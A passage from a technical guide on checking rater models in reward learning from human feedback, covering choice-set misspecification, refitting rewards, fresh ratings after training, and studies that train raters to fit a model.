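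The results are compatible with Hong and colleagues' theorem. A short-sighted person behaves very differently from a Boltzmann-rational one, so the divergence is large and the theorem allows a large error.

### Misjudging which options people considered

A rater model also assumes which options the person was choosing between. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the hypothetical example of a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts because its flashy packaging caught their eye. The shopper never noticed a cheaper pack with more peanuts. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two will infer that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

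Freedman and colleagues simulated such mistakes with people demonstrating routes across grids that contained lava. In each of their five categories of mistake, the median loss of true reward was zero, so the mistake often made no difference. But when the person had overlooked the best route and the robot was unaware of some routes the person had considered, the average loss was 2.06 and the largest was 24.7. The person then chose the least bad of several poor routes. This could be the worst route on the robot's list, which led the robot to infer that the person preferred long routes through lava.

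The average loss was only 0.23 when the robot's set of options included everything the person had considered, even though the person had overlooked the best route. Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest assuming a large set of options. This reduces the damage but doesn't prevent it, since the peanut mistake comes from assuming too many options. They drew most of the sets at random, so the averages don't show how often real people cause each kind of error.

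The problem is less likely in a paired comparison because both options are on the screen. It can occur when raters choose from a long list or rewrite an answer themselves. If raters open only two of five answers, the developer should record which two and fit the model to those.

### Refitting the reward under each surviving model

General theorems can't establish how sensitive a particular reward is to the choice of rater model, but a developer can test this by refitting the reward. Several rater models may pass the earlier checks, either because their held-out losses are too close to separate or because model recovery showed that the analysis can't reliably distinguish them. The developer learns a reward under each of these models from the same ratings and compares the results.

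Overall agreement between the rewards is a poor guide to whether they can be trusted. Two rewards that rank 100 answers identically, except that the first and fifth are swapped, agree on 99.9% of the 4,950 pairs but disagree about the best answer. Training pushes the system towards the top of the ranking, so the developer should compare the answers there. Refitting one model on several random samples of raters also helps, because it shows how much the ranking changes through sampling alone.

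The more important comparison is between trained systems. The developer trains one system on each reward, then scores every system with every reward. The scales of the rewards aren't comparable, so each score needs a common reference, such as 0 for the original system and 1 for the best system under that reward. Suppose two models survive, one in which raters read everything and one in which they often miss caveats:

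| System | Score if raters read everything | Score if raters miss caveats |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0 |
| Trained on the first reward | 1 | −0.5 |
| Trained on the second reward | 0.6 | 1 |

Until planted caveats show which rater model is right, the system trained on the second reward is the safer choice because it improves on the original under either rater model.

When all the surviving models lead to much the same behaviour, the developer needn't choose between them. This is only reassuring if the models differ in their important assumptions about raters. Three models that all assume raters read everything will lead to similar behaviour even if that assumption is wrong.

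### Testing on a task with a known reward

The developer next tests the whole process on a task whose reward they have set, as Knox and colleagues did with their delivery game. For a chatbot, raters might judge replies on behalf of an imaginary customer for whom a correct price is worth 4 points, brevity 2 and a friendly tone 1. The developer fits the rater model without using those numbers and checks whether it recovers the same ratios. If the three features add 1.2, 1.2 and 0.3 to the log-odds, the ratios are 4 to 4 to 1, and brevity counts for twice as much as it should.

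The developer then trains a system on the fitted reward and scores it against the customer's list of points. Failure is serious because the real task is probably harder. Success is weaker evidence, since raters who follow a written list may judge differently from raters who rely on their own values. The test task should therefore share whatever makes the real one difficult, such as long answers or errors that are hard to spot.

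### Collecting fresh ratings after training

Training changes the system's outputs, so a reward that was accurate on the original outputs may be inaccurate on the new ones. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) splits the learned reward into a true part and a spurious part, and shows that optimisation magnifies the error. In one example, training lowers the true acceptance rate even though the reward looked predictive beforehand.

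An invented example shows how this happens. Suppose 99% of a chatbot's answers are ordinary, and people would accept 80% of them on reflection. The other 1% are confident but usually wrong, and people would accept only 20% of those. The learned reward is 0 for ordinary answers and 3 for confident ones. A standard form of training multiplies the share of each kind of answer by exp(reward / λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the original system, then rescales the shares to add up to 100%. With λ = 0.5, confident answers grow from 1% to 80%, and the share of all answers that people would accept on reflection falls from 79% to 32%. Yet only 2% of random pairs from the original system would contain one answer of each kind, so the error would hardly affect accuracy on held-out ratings.

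The developer can address this by collecting new ratings on the trained system's outputs. Suppose the learned reward predicts that 80% of raters will prefer the trained system's answers to the original's, but only 58% do in 400 new comparisons, each from a different rater. The margin of error is about 5 points, so the reward clearly overstates the improvement. The developer can repeat this check at several stages of training. If the learned reward keeps rising while raters' approval falls, training has gone on too long.

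*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) offers a partial substitute. It refits the reward, giving more weight to old ratings of outputs that the current system is likely to produce. This works only if the old data contain enough such outputs. In the example above, if each rating concerned a single answer, 10,000 old ratings would be about as informative after weighting as 155 new ones. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* studies people who learn as they act, and its guarantee on the reward similarly depends on how often they encountered each situation.

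Finding rare failures requires deliberate sampling. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) analyses feedback that is misleading only in some cases, and finds that the difficulty depends on how common those cases are, how strong the bias is and how far apart the possible rewards are. If feedback is misleading on 1% of prompts, 400 random comparisons will include about four such prompts. The developer should therefore choose extra prompts where an error would have serious consequences or where the surviving models disagree.

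Fresh ratings also repeat the raters' blind spots. If people missed the caveat the first time, they will probably miss it again and approve of a system that leaves it out. Some of the new outputs should go to specialists who have more time and can check the facts.

### Changing the model or the questions

If the raters' answers contain the needed information but the formula extracts it incorrectly, the developer should change the formula, for example by adding a position term.

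No formula can recover a preference that never influenced an answer. If raters miss an error, the developer has to change what the raters see, using the highlighting or fact-checks described earlier, or change the questions on the form. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* suggests collecting separate datasets for different rater models. With a lottery, for example, questions about outcomes would show that winning is better than losing, while questions about decisions would show that buying the ticket was a mistake.

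### Training raters to answer as the model assumes

The same paper tests a third remedy, changing how raters judge so that their answers fit the model. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues ran three randomised studies with the delivery game, in which everyone learned what each event was worth. They tried to move raters towards judging by partial return (the rewards within a clip) or by regret (how far the clip falls short of the best possible behaviour).

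In the first study, the screen displayed each clip's partial return or regret. Calculating these requires the true reward, so the study only shows what is possible. In the second, raters learned to calculate one of the two quantities, practised with feedback, and then judged 50 pairs without help. The third study changed only the question. A control group saw "Which path do you prefer?", while the other raters saw questions about "better immediate outcomes" or "better decision-making". The table gives the share of choices that matched an error-free version of the intended rule.

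| Study | Intended rule | Raters (treated, control) | Control group | Treated group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the quantity | Partial return | 39, 42 | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Displaying the quantity | Regret | 43, 42 | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training | Partial return | 10, 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Training | Regret | 10, 10 | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Changing the question | Partial return | 9, 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% |
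| Changing the question | Regret | 9, 9 | 69.9% | 68.7% |

All the differences except the last were statistically significant. Agreement with the regret model had less room to improve in the second and third studies, because untrained raters already followed that model in about 70% of their choices.

Two follow-ups tested how far the effects extend. In the first, raters trained on the delivery game and then judged a space game with different rewards. Those trained on partial return matched it more often than a control group (86.3% against 60.0%), but regret training made no difference (72.6% against 72.9%). The regret group found it harder to stay focused, and the researchers suspect fatigue. In the second, which used a version of the delivery game with random tunnels, new questions didn't significantly move raters towards the intended rules. One question moved them significantly towards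 regret, although it was meant to encourage a different rule.

Better conformity usually produced a better reward, but raters trained on partial return followed the rule well and the reward learned from their answers still often led to poor behaviour. The random clips included too few pairs that ended at different times, the same gap that spoiled Knox and colleagues' first round of ratings. Adding 50 simulated answers to such pairs improved the results. The identifiability check is therefore still needed when raters have been trained.

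The significance tests overstate the evidence from the two practical methods because they treat hundreds of choices from nine or ten people as independent. In the training study, the researchers excluded 9 of 19 recruits from the control group and 9 of 19 from the partial return group for poor understanding or attention, but only 1 of 11 from the regret group, so the remaining groups may not be comparable. The question shown to the trained groups also named the rule, for example by asking which path had "the highest score so far", so the effect isn't due to training alone.

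A deeper worry is that conformity to a taught rule may hide what raters value. On a seven-point scale, where 7 meant always agreeing with the rule, raters trained on partial return gave an average of 4.2, against 6.3 for those trained on regret. The partial-return group often followed a rule they only partly accepted. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues aim to change how people express their values without changing the values themselves. Their studies can't show whether this works for people's own values, because the researchers gave every participant a goal to work towards.

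Suppose a developer trains raters to judge kindness by counting sympathetic phrases. The raters become consistent and the model predicts them well, so every check on fit improves, but the reward now measures sympathetic phrases rather than kindness. Training raters seems reasonable when they are there to extend the developer's judgement, in Coyne's sense, but much harder to defend when they are supposed to show what the public thinks. Either way, the developer should keep an untrained comparison group and let trained raters mark answers where they disagree with the rule.

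### Matching the response to the failure

From the start, the developer should treat not using the reward as a real option. They can keep the original system, write explicit rules for the parts of the task that allow it, or use the reward only for the kinds of output on which it passed validation.

| Failed check | First response | When not to use the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Different rewards predict the same ratings | Add comparisons or questions that separate them, or defend an assumption that does | The remaining rewards lead to importantly different behaviour |
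| Simulated rewards don't come back | Look for bugs, try more starting points, simplify the model or plan more ratings | Recovery stays poor for the values real raters show |
| The analysis confuses two rater models | Keep both and refit the reward under each | The two rewards produce different systems and neither system is acceptable under both |
| A length or position rule predicts new choices equally well | Test padded answers and swapped orders | The reward still adds nothing to the simple rule |
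| Simulated answers lack a pattern found in the real ones | Add the missing habit, then repeat the checks | The pattern involves a costly error and no revised model reproduces it |
| Raters agree with themselves more than with each other | Clarify the instructions, then fit a hierarchical or mixture model | Nobody can justify a way of combining the conflicting preferences |
| Raters miss planted errors | Highlight the evidence, allow more time or use specialists | Such errors matter in use and raters still miss them |
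| The process fails on a task with a known reward | Find the stage that failed and run the task again | The failure remains |
| Fresh raters don't prefer the trained outputs as predicted | Add the new ratings, refit and train less strongly | The gap returns after each round |
| Trained raters follow a rule they reject | Go back to untrained raters and change the model instead | The only model that fits depends on that rule |
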